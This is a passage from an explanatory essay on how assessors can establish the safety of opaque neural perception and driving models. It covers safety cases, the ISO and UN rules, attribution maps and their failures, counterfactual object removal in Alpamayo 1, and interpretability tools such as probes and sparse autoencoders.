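- The car behaves safely when it meets something outside those conditions.
- The detector responds to cyclists, and not to things that happen to accompany them.
- When the detector misses a cyclist, the rest of the vehicle still prevents a collision.

**Training data.** The manufacturer would count its pictures by lighting, distance, viewing angle and type of bicycle, and compare the counts with the city's traffic. It would also have a second group check the labels. Hawkins and colleagues give two medical examples of what can go wrong. DeepMind trained a model to detect acute kidney failure on data that came 93.6 per cent from male patients. In a study of eye disease, one model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists settled the disputed labels among themselves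 instead of taking a majority vote. Engineers can check such things without inspecting the network, but they can count only the properties they have thought of; Pomerleau, for example, would have had to think of counting roads without grass.

A claim about a model's performance in the stated conditions has to be tested on pictures that were not used in training. A team that trains ten versions and keeps the one that does best on a set of pictures has, in effect, trained on that set, so AMLAS requires separate verification data. The results also have to be broken down, because a good average could hide failures on particular groups. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence of a bias towards missing pedestrians who are children or have darker skin. Errors also differ in their consequences, since a miss at 15 metres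 is worse than one at 80. All of this evidence can be gathered without looking inside the network, although deciding how many test miles are enough is a hard statistical problem.

**Behaviour outside the conditions.** The manufacturer can test the car with snow, a dirty lens or an unusual cargo bike, and can add a monitor that detects unfamiliar pictures. SMIRK has such a monitor, a second network that compares each picture with the training data. It is meant to prevent needless braking, so SMIRK does not brake when a picture looks unfamiliar. That may be reasonable with an attentive driver at the wheel. A car without one could drive on towards a cyclist whose yellow cape resembles nothing in the training pictures, so it should slow down when a picture looks unfamiliar. An assessor can test all this from outside, even if the monitor works by reading the detector's activations.

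Opacity causes the most trouble when an assessor has to establish that a model relies on the right evidence. If the toy detector's third patch responds to a strip of pale road, the detector may pass every test in a city with pale cycle lanes and fail in a city without them. An engineer can get some evidence of this without access to the weights. She can paste the same cyclist onto dark asphalt, or remove the cyclist and leave the pale strip, and see whether the output changes. But she has to suspect the strip first, and she might find reason to by inspecting the network.

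Inspection is useful if it reveals dependencies that testers would not have thought to vary. Sufficiently varied tests would in principle expose any harmful shortcut, but Pomerleau's experience at the bridge suggests that testers often can't anticipate the variety of the road. They would still need to run a test to confirm any dependency that inspection reveals.

**Handling of misses.** To test what happens when the detector misses a cyclist, engineers can delete the cyclist from its output in a simulator and check whether the radar, or the program that tracks objects from one image to the next, still makes the car brake. Hawkins and colleagues allow less to be required of the network if it has such backups. They also allow this if a human supervises it, provided the engineers account for people's tendency to trust machines too much. Engineers can assess both kinds of protection without looking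 inside the network. Safe handling of misses is much harder to show for an end-to-end model, because it may have no list of objects from which to delete the cyclist.

SMIRK shows that a team can write a complete safety case without explaining the network. Borg and colleagues state that its models provide no explanations of their outputs, but claim that their evidence is sufficient. They also kept the problem very simple. SMIRK drives on a simulated single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, and its safety case still required 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. Its operational design domain excludes bicycles. On a real city street, a car will meet far more situations that its developers did not test, so an assessor has a greater need for some reason to think that the test results will carry over.

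### What the standards ask

When a detector performs every multiplication correctly but still misses the cyclist in the yellow cape, the failure falls under ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality). It is not a malfunction in the sense of ISO 26262. Borg and colleagues explain that SOTIF requires engineers to verify the system in the hazardous situations they know about, search for ones they don't, and repeat this until the remaining risk is small enough. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, SOTIF requires a numerical criterion or target for each hazard but does not supply one for AI-based functions.

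When they wrote, no standard dealt explicitly with learned models in driving. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, was still a draft, which ISO published in 2024. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes it as an extension of the two older standards to machine learning that moves the emphasis from the implementation to the data and tools. The paper also criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. In the cyclist example, the standard would help a manufacturer to show that the detector misses no more than, say, one cyclist in a thousand, but not to work out whether that rate is good enough.

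AMLAS is guidance, not a formal standard, but it is the most explicit about explanations. It always requires evidence of performance and of robustness, meaning that the model copes with inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. It treats interpretability as a "soft constraint", which counts as a safety requirement only if the developers can link it to a safety outcome. The manufacturer of the cyclist detector could make that link through its claim about the right evidence, but AMLAS does not require it to. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also centres on a safety case and sets no pass mark of its own.

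### What the law asks, as of late 2026

The most important change in 2026 came on 24 June, when WP.29, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where governments approve vehicle types, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries with other systems.

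Under both the UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR), a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer does this with a safety management system and a documented safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, which an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews. UN News (2026) adds that independent audits must cover the management system and that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafting group's co-chair from Japan told WP.29 that the rules rely more on these elements, and on monitoring vehicles in service, than on fixed tests with pass marks.

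These accounts do not list an explanation of what the model computes as an element. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the careful driver a "technology-neutral comparator" and lets manufacturers choose how to make the comparison. An assessor may still find a safety case unconvincing without some account of why the model behaves as it does, and this approach does not prevent a manufacturer from offering one.

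Governments have not settled what to require of learned models. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper on end-to-end systems to the UN working group, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. It raises concerns that the systems' decisions are hard to inspect, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the cause of an accident is hard to find, and it proposes discussing whether such systems need their own requirements. Later that month the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's organisation instead, with audited processes for data, training, testing and changes to the model. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve model updates. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises WP.29's earlier advice that an update must not significantly change a certified function without renewed certification.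 With an opaque model, it is hard to tell in advance which functions an update will change.

Assessors may also lack the expertise to do what the new rules require. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, a summary of a proposal for a UN working group on AI, warns that approval authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing AI development. In Burrell's terms, this is opacity through lack of training, which regulators can address.

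The legal force of the UN rules still depends on individual countries. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month objection period ending at the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets out an EU approval procedure for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the people deploying them to interpret their output, but it applies to type-approved cars only indirectly, through future vehicle legislation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same benchmark as the UN, the careful and competent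 human driver. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened a consultation in July 2026 on updating its voluntary guidance, with comments due by July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case among the possible chapters. China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions.

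### Who needs an explanation, and of what

Several people, including the safety assessor, might ask why a car did not brake for a cyclist, and an answer that satisfies one of them may be useless to another.

A developer can use an explanation of the detector as a lead to test. If an inspection method suggests that the detector depends on pale road, she can collect pictures of cyclists on dark roads, retrain the network and measure the result. A wrong suggestion wastes some of her time. The assessor needs a faithful explanation, because a wrong one may support approval of a dangerous car. The explanation must also cover the detector's behaviour over a whole class of situations, since an accurate account of how it handled one picture is little guide to how it will handle the next thousand.

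A crash investigator, by contrast, studies one event, such as the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. She needs to know what the system received, what it computed and what change would have prevented the collision. The recorded data have to be good enough to reproduce the failure.

A safety driver, who sits in a test car ready to take over, has the least time. Atakishiyev and colleagues say a typical takeover takes a few seconds, so a paragraph about the detector's reasoning would do more harm than good. A display of the objects the car has recognised might help, because a driver who sees a cyclist on the road but not on the display has reason to brake. In many designs a passenger can't intervene and mainly needs to know how far to trust the car. A fluent but unfaithful explanation is dangerous here because it can increase the passenger's trust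 without making the car drive any better.

Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases in September 2023 for methods that might meet such needs, and ended up with 84 publications. They found five roles for them:

- **Interpretable design** makes part of the model itself readable. One pedestrian detector, for example, learned typical examples of pedestrians that engineers could lay out on a chart and examine.
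- **Surrogate models** are simpler programs that imitate the opaque one. The reviewers warn that it is difficult to measure how faithfully they do so.
- **Interpretable monitoring** uses a readable program to check the opaque model while the car is driving. SMIRK has a small example, a set of rules that includes the fact that pedestrians don't fly.
- **Auxiliary explanations** are additional outputs of the model, such as a map of what it has recognised.
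- **Interpretable validation** uses readable programs to control the other road users in a test, so that engineers can understand the situations in which the car fails.

Validation is the role closest to the assessor's own work, and only five of the publications dealt with it. Validation also leaves the driving model as opaque as before.

The reviewers' evidence does not quite support their conclusion that explanation methods are essential for safe and trustworthy driving systems. They selected papers that proposed such methods to improve safety or trust, so the collection shows what researchers hoped to achieve but cannot show that cars with explanations are safer than cars without them. The reviewers do carefully distinguish a system whose causal chain an outside auditor can follow from one that only adds an explanation to its output, and they note that this explanation may not reflect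 the real causes. An auditor cannot follow the causal chain of any system that relies on an opaque detector.

Researchers have begun to adapt the safety case to newer driving models. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) does this for vision-language-action models, using one called SimLingo. Such a model can give every person on the list a readable answer, which makes it even more important for the assessor to check whether the answer is faithful.

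## Finding which parts of the image a decision depends on

Pomerleau called the network that swerved at the bridge ALVINN, for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. It was tiny by today's standards, with an input image of 30 by 32 pixels, five hidden units and 30 outputs for steering directions, or 4,950 connections in all, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's project page, *Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network*. Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992), reports that ALVINN could learn to steer a converted Chevrolet van from a person's driving in under five minutes, and could then drive at up to 55 miles per hour.

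The thesis claims that neural networks "are not just black boxes", and for a network this small that was partly true. Pomerleau could draw all 960 weights leading into one hidden unit as a picture. In one picture, the positive weights formed a road-shaped patch on the left, and the unit's outgoing weights favoured a sharp left turn, so the unit steered the van back toward the road when it appeared on that side. But a picture of weights doesn't show whether a unit responds to the asphalt or to the grass beside it. Scientific American reported that Pomerleau had to vary the images to find that out.

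The roadside grass that ALVINN followed was a shortcut, a cue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. Training for only a few minutes made shortcuts likely, and a test on another stretch of the same road would not have exposed this one. Pomerleau found it crucial to add artificial images of rare situations to the camera recordings.

### Mistaking the effect for the cause

Models that learn by imitating a driver can also pick up shortcuts from the driver's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera that sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can achieve a low training error by braking only when the light is on. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it would never brake. If the dashboard were masked, the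 network would have to learn to brake for pedestrians, and would drive better despite having less information.

The brake light is only an illustration, but de Haan and his colleagues measured the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, they trained one network on the ordinary game screen and another on a screen that also showed the player's previous move. The second network was better at predicting an expert's moves in recordings it had not trained on, but worse at playing the game.

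De Haan and his colleagues cite driving results by Wang and others from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One model received the current view and the car's recent positions, and the other received only the view. The model with the history had a slightly lower prediction error on recorded driving (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989). When driving, it covered about half the distance (144.92 against 268.95) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38), although the collision figures have wide margins. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and his colleagues deliberately added the misleading cue in their own experiments. It treats copying the previous action as a widespread problem and studies it in more realistic settings.

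The worse driver scored better on recordings, which is a problem for an assessor, and no amount of recorded driving of the same kind would have corrected this. De Haan and his colleagues found the right cues by intervening. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs. Then they either let versions using different subsets act and compared the results, or asked an expert what to do in situations where the versions disagreed.

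### How an attribution map is made

Pomerleau had to guess which images to try. An attribution map is meant to reduce this guesswork. It marks how much each part of the input contributed to the output according to a stated rule, of which there are many.

The simplest method is the plain gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input. Backpropagation, which computes how the error changes with each weight, can compute these rates just as easily. In the toy detector, while both hidden units are active, the rates are the multipliers in its one-line formula: 0.33, 0.72, 1.26 and −0.09. They describe how the score would change if a patch became very slightly brighter.

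Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the brightness of its patch. For the picture (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5), this gives 0.33, 0.36, 1.26 and −0.045. The four numbers add up to 1.905, which is the detector's score before it subtracts the constant 1.5.

Larger networks cause trouble for both rules, because a score can level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both rules give x no credit, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the picture with a baseline, usually an all-black picture, and collects the gradients along the way from one to the other:

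IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the picture, b the baseline, F the network's output and i the input being assessed. As α goes from 0 to 1, the black picture brightens into the real one. In practice, a computer averages the gradient over 20 to 300 of these intermediate pictures and multiplies the average by the input's total change. In the example, the gradient is 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1, and 0 as it rises from 1 to 2. The average is therefore ½, and the contribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

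The contributions from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In the toy detector, both hidden units stay active all the way from a black baseline to the example picture, so integrated gradients gives the same numbers as gradient times input, but a white baseline gives very different numbers.

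| Patch | Brightness | Gradient | Contribution, black baseline | Contribution, white baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| x3 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0 |
| x4 | 0.5 | −0.09 | −0.045 | 0.045 |
| Sum | | | 1.905 | −0.315 |

The third patch ranks first when the comparison is with a black picture. It scores zero against a white picture because it is already fully bright, yet darkening it to 0.4 changed the detector's output to "no cyclist". Neither column shows whether the patch is a wheel rim or a strip of pale road.

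Sundararajan and his colleagues could find no experiment that would distinguish a faulty map from a faulty network, so they chose their rule by setting out axioms that a fair rule should satisfy. One axiom is that two networks with identical outputs for every input must get identical maps. Integrated gradients satisfies it, so doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it leaves the toy network's map unchanged. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original paper's claims that its axioms lead to a unique method. They provide four other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

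The popular SHAP method is based on a rival rule, which switches the inputs from baseline to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each input causes. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first goes from 0 to 1 while the second goes from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the rival rule gives each input half. Sundararajan and his colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

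*Grad-CAM* (2016) works at a coarser scale. Image networks usually contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position, so their activations form grids that line up with the image. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last convolutional layer, multiplies each one by its average gradient for the chosen output, and adds them up. On a street scene, it might highlight the area around a cyclist without separating the wheels from the rider or the road just below.

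### NVIDIA's maps of PilotNet

NVIDIA designed a method to map which parts of a road image influence PilotNet, its end-to-end steering network. PilotNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and it outputs one divided by the radius of the turn. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) explains how the mapping works. The method averages the activations in each convolutional layer, enlarges the last layer's average to the size of the one before, multiplies the two, and repeats this back through the layers to the input image. The resulting map highlights regions that are active in every convolutional layer.

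The maps looked sensible. They highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars, and mostly left out a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. On a road without markings, they highlighted the cars parked at the side. In another picture they highlighted the grass at the edge of the road, which Bojarski and colleagues took as a sign that PilotNet uses visual cues as human drivers do. ALVINN had also used roadside grass as a cue, which stopped working when it reached a bridge.

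A more basic weakness is that the calculation never uses the steering output or the last three layers, which turn the activations into a steering command. Replacing all the weights in those layers with random numbers would make the car steer nonsensically but leave the map unchanged.

Bojarski and colleagues tested how the highlighted regions affected steering in a separate experiment. They divided each picture into the highlighted regions, widened by 30 pixels, and everything else, then shifted one part sideways while keeping the other in place. Across 200 pictures, shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole picture, while shifting the rest had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions, taken together, controlled the steering. It doesn't show how much the grass contributed, because the lane markings, cars and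 grass all moved at once.

### Tests the maps failed

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods of making saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, which should change any map that depends on what the network learned. They compared the maps before and after by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank all the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

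The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed completely, because its maps did not change however much of the network the team randomised. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of a large image network. But when the comparison included the sign of each contribution, the correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation fell to zero almost at once.

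With gradient times input, a pixel with the value 0 contributes 0 whatever the weights are, so a black background drops out of the map and the outline of the object stays. A viewer may then conclude that the network has found the object. Adebayo and colleagues found that some of the maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

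Their second test trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures, so its answers have no sound basis for a map to show. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general result. It covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's contribution depends only on its own function.

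The idea behind the proof can be shown with a single input. One model's output equals the brightness of a patch. A second model's output rises from 0 for a black patch to 0.6 at a brightness of 0.4, then falls, passing through 0.5 at a brightness of 0.5. For a patch of brightness 0.5 and a black baseline, completeness requires a contribution of 0.5 in both models. Making the patch slightly brighter would raise the first model's output and lower the second's, but someone who sees only the contribution can't tell which model she has.

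Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any two ways a model might behave near the picture, there are two models that behave in those ways and get the same contribution. If a test uses the contribution to decide whether a model responds to an input, its guaranteed success rates on models that respond and on models that don't add up to at most 1, which a coin toss matches by being right half the time on each. The theorem applies to any class of models rich enough to include such pairs, including neural networks of reasonable size.

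Training might rarely produce such models. To check, the team trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, then used the contributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data such as credit applications, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

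### The replies, and the uses that remain

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied directly to the randomisation tests, arguing that their results depend on the pictures used. If every picture contains one object, any reasonable map will mark it, so the maps for a trained and a random network will look alike. The paper therefore built pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked the right object, and its maps clearly differed from a random network's, which weakens the case against that method in particular. The same problem can arise in street scenes, where a map that marks the only cyclist may simply be marking the most conspicuous shape.

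The test has become fairly standard. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to object detectors, the kind of network that would find a cyclist, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its own maps changed a great deal when the weights were random. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, which can also be true of a wrong map.

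The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues holds for groups of inputs as well as single ones, but their image experiments treated every pixel as a separate input. This is a weakness of the experiments, because a cyclist covers thousands of pixels and no developer needs to know what one pixel does. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that assigning credit to inputs one at a time fails even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and that assigning it to groups can succeed. It therefore argues for networks designed to work with groups from the start, which doesn't help someone who has to inspect an existing detector.

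Attribution methods still have some uses despite these problems. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient correctly detects whether a model responds to a small enough change, but this doesn't cover a change as large as removing a cyclist from the image. Integrated gradients exactly accounts for the difference between the model's output for a picture and its output for the baseline. In a study reported in the Grad-CAM paper, the maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

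These maps are probably most useful for suggesting what to test. In the toy example, a developer who sees the third patch ranked first can darken it step by step and will find that the detector stops reporting a cyclist when the patch's brightness falls below about 0.68. An assessor cannot use a map as evidence that a detector ignores the pale road, because an input with a contribution of zero may still decide the output.

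Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with changed inputs. They calculate how many runs it takes to find out whether a 5 per cent change in the input can move the output by more than 1 per cent, assuming the output never changes faster than the input does. For one pixel, five runs at random settings would detect such an effect at least 92 per cent of the time. For ten pixels varied together, detecting it 90 per cent of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method cannot work for all the pixels in a camera picture. It becomes practical if testers change a whole object instead of individual pixels.

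### Removing one object

A tester deletes one object from a street image, fills the gap with plausible background, and runs the model again. If the planned path changes, the model was responding to something in the deleted region.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, did this on a large scale and called it Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. They tested Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on 210 pictures from nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. From each drive they took the picture with the most objects. One program found the objects, a second traced their outlines, and an image generator painted out each object in turn, producing 3,062 edited pictures.

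Alpamayo produces several possible paths at random, so the team averaged them into one path for the original picture and one for the edited picture. They then measured the average distance between corresponding points on the two paths. If a path has four points and removing a cyclist moves them by 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 metres, the average shift is 0.4 metres. This is the usual displacement error, except that it compares two of the model's own paths instead of comparing the model's path with a human driver's.

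| Object removed | Number | Average shift (m) | Range of the middle half (m) | Scenes where it had the largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 0.085–0.763 | 9 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 0.089–0.703 | 30 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 0.071–0.624 | 41 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 0.059–0.643 | 48 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 0.059–0.565 | 1 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.054–0.393 | 78 |

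Some of these results are encouraging. Traffic lights had more effect than cars, even though they are small in the picture. Among the 119 lights whose colour the team could determine, removing a red one moved the path by 0.758 metres on average, and removing a green one moved it by 0.229 metres. Other results are odd. Removing a fire hydrant moved the path by an average of 0.540 metres across 17 hydrants, more than removing a person did. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one who was stepping into the car's way.

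The odd results may not mean much, because the rankings were unstable. Panda and colleagues ran everything three times with different random numbers. Only 5.7 per cent of objects kept their exact rank within the scene, and 39.7 per cent of those in the top three stayed there. The gap between an object's best and worst rank averaged 4.7 places. With about 15 objects in a scene, random ranks would give an average gap of more than 7, so the rankings contain some information, but not enough to support a claim about a particular object.

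Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. That may be right, but random variation between runs would look the same. The obvious control, which they don't report, is to run the unedited picture twice and measure how far the average path moves. If it moved by 0.3 metres, a shift of 0.348 metres for a removed car would be mostly noise. They also found that 49.3 per cent of removals brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's, and read this as a sign that the model takes in the scene as a whole. But one would also expect about half if the removals had changed the accuracy at random.

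### How an edited picture can mislead

An edit always changes more than the object. The shadow of a deleted cyclist may stay on the road, or the new asphalt may have a slightly different texture. Sundararajan and his colleagues had warned that a network's output might change just because the network has never seen anything like the altered picture. Panda and colleagues filled the gap realistically because this reduces the risk compared with a black rectangle, but some risk remains, and larger objects need larger repairs. In their data, the objects whose removal moved the path most covered 38,706 pixels on average, and those ranked second covered 13,932. Buses may rank high because the model relies on them, or because the image generator had to fill in a large part of the street. To separate these explanations, an engineer could repaint an equally large piece of empty road and see how far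 the path moves.

Another approach is to check the quality of the edits. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), which removes objects to test a model's written reasoning, chose its removal method by asking people to judge the results. This catches bad edits, but networks can respond to patterns that mean nothing to people, as the school bus made of stripes showed. An edited image that looks right to people may therefore still contain something that affects the model.

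An unchanged path is even harder to interpret. Suppose a car stops at a crossing where the light is red and a cyclist is riding across. If an engineer removes either one, the car still stops for the other. Each removal therefore gives a shift of zero, although the car responds properly to the light and the cyclist. She can remove them together, but 15 objects have 32,768 possible combinations, so she has to choose which ones to try.

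The size of a shift in the path also doesn't show its direction. If removing a cyclist moves the path by 0.4 metres, the model may have been steering away from the cyclist or closer to them. An assessor would do better to measure the distance from the path to the cyclist's original position, and the car's speed as it passes.

Each removal tests the model on only one picture. If deleting a cyclist 15 metres ahead in daylight makes the car stop braking, something in that region of the picture was making it brake. At night the same model might depend on the bicycle's rear light and miss a cyclist who has none. To support a claim about cyclists in general, an assessor needs removals from scenes that represent the stated conditions of use, with enough cyclists at each distance and in each kind of light. Panda and colleagues chose the most crowded moments, blacked out every camera except the front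 one, and gave the model a single still image, so their averages don't describe the model's normal driving. Their 28 bicycles are also too few to divide by distance or lighting. The results list people and bicycles but not cyclists, so deleting a moving cyclist's bicycle would presumably have left the rider in the picture.

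## Searching the network's internals for recognisable features

Deleting a cyclist from an image can show that the planned path depends on the cyclist, but not how. Mechanistic interpretability studies the steps the model takes between the image and the path. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to some property of the input, and then for how the network combines them. If they could do this completely for a driving model, an assessor could check whether it has a "cyclist" feature and whether that feature leads to braking.

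### A car detector that people could read

The best-known early success came from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. The researchers found a unit in one of its later layers that responds to cars, and traced it back to units in earlier layers that respond to windows and wheels. The car unit detects windows at the top of the region it covers and wheels at the bottom. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a set of notes on the essay, lists the car's body as a third ingredient. This learned pattern is much like the hand-written rule of two wheels with a person above them.

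Olah and colleagues use the term "circuit" for a group of features and the weights that connect them. The weight of 0.6 in the toy detector meant nothing because nobody knew what x3 or h2 stood for. People can interpret a weight once they know which features it connects.

This approach depends on correctly identifying what the units detect, and Olah and colleagues checked this carefully. For a family of units that seemed to detect curves, they generated images that maximised each unit's activation, and the images showed curves. They collected the photographs that activated the units most, drew artificial curves, and rotated the pictures until one unit stopped responding and its neighbour became active. Finally, they set weights by hand according to their theory of how the units worked, and these largely reproduced the originals. They still could not rule out that the units occasionally respond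 to something else. Other researchers had argued that such units often detect a texture that merely accompanies the object, as in the example of the cyclist and the pale road.

### One unit, several meanings

Most units are harder to name than the car unit. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and cat legs but also to the fronts of cars. In the layer after the car unit, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs.

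Olah and colleagues call this superposition. The network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. An invented layer with two units can carry three features this way:

| In the picture | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 |
| Red light | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Someone who studied unit A alone would find that it responds to both wheels and red lights, and might name it after whichever they noticed first. The two units together identify which of the three things is present, as long as only one is. But a bicycle with a dog in its basket gives (1, 1), the same as a red light at 1.41 times its usual strength.

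The overlap is severe here because there are only two units. A layer with hundreds of units can form an enormous number of combinations that barely overlap, so it confuses features only slightly while using far fewer units than one per feature. These confusions matter most when features that rarely occur together appear in the same picture, and such pictures are also rare in tests.

Superposition makes circuits hard to read as well. If two connected units each represent five features, the weight between them may stand for any of 25 connections. Researchers therefore usually look for features in combinations of units.

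### Choosing a layer and training a probe

To search a driving model, an engineer first has to choose a layer. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, recommend one that summarises the whole scene, that the choice of path depends on, and that isn't too large. A layer near the camera may describe edges and patches without representing a cyclist as such. A layer near the output may contain little except the path. If some connections bypass the chosen layer, the model can use information about cyclists that the engineer won't find there.

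The simplest tool for searching a layer is a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations. The engineer runs several thousand labelled pictures through the model, records the activations x for each, and trains the formula

probability of a cyclist = 1/(1 + e^−(v·x + c))

where v has one number per unit, c is a constant, and v·x means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe does well on new pictures, the activations contain information that distinguishes scenes with cyclists from scenes without them.

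The activations may contain information that the model doesn't use. For example, a planner that has learned to follow the lane may still carry traces of everything in the camera image. The probe can also learn a shortcut, such as detecting pale cycle lanes. To test whether the path depends on what the probe found, the engineer can subtract the direction v from the activations and rerun the rest of the model, but this also removes anything else that lies along v. Probes are also limited to features that someone has thought to label.

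### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary from the activations themselves. The reconstruction is

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant starting point, each d is a direction in the space of activations, and each z is the strength of that feature in the present picture. The autoencoder computes the strengths with zₖ = ReLU(wₖ·(x − b) + βₖ), so they are never negative. Training adjusts b, the directions d, and the numbers w and β to minimise

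‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the real activations. The second penalises every feature in use, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

In the two-unit layer above, the autoencoder could describe (1, 1) as one wheel plus one dog, with a total strength of 2, or as a red light with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty on total strength favours the red light. This is the correct description for nearly every picture, but not for the one of the bicycle with the dog. The method assumes that few features are present at once, which may not be true on a crowded street.

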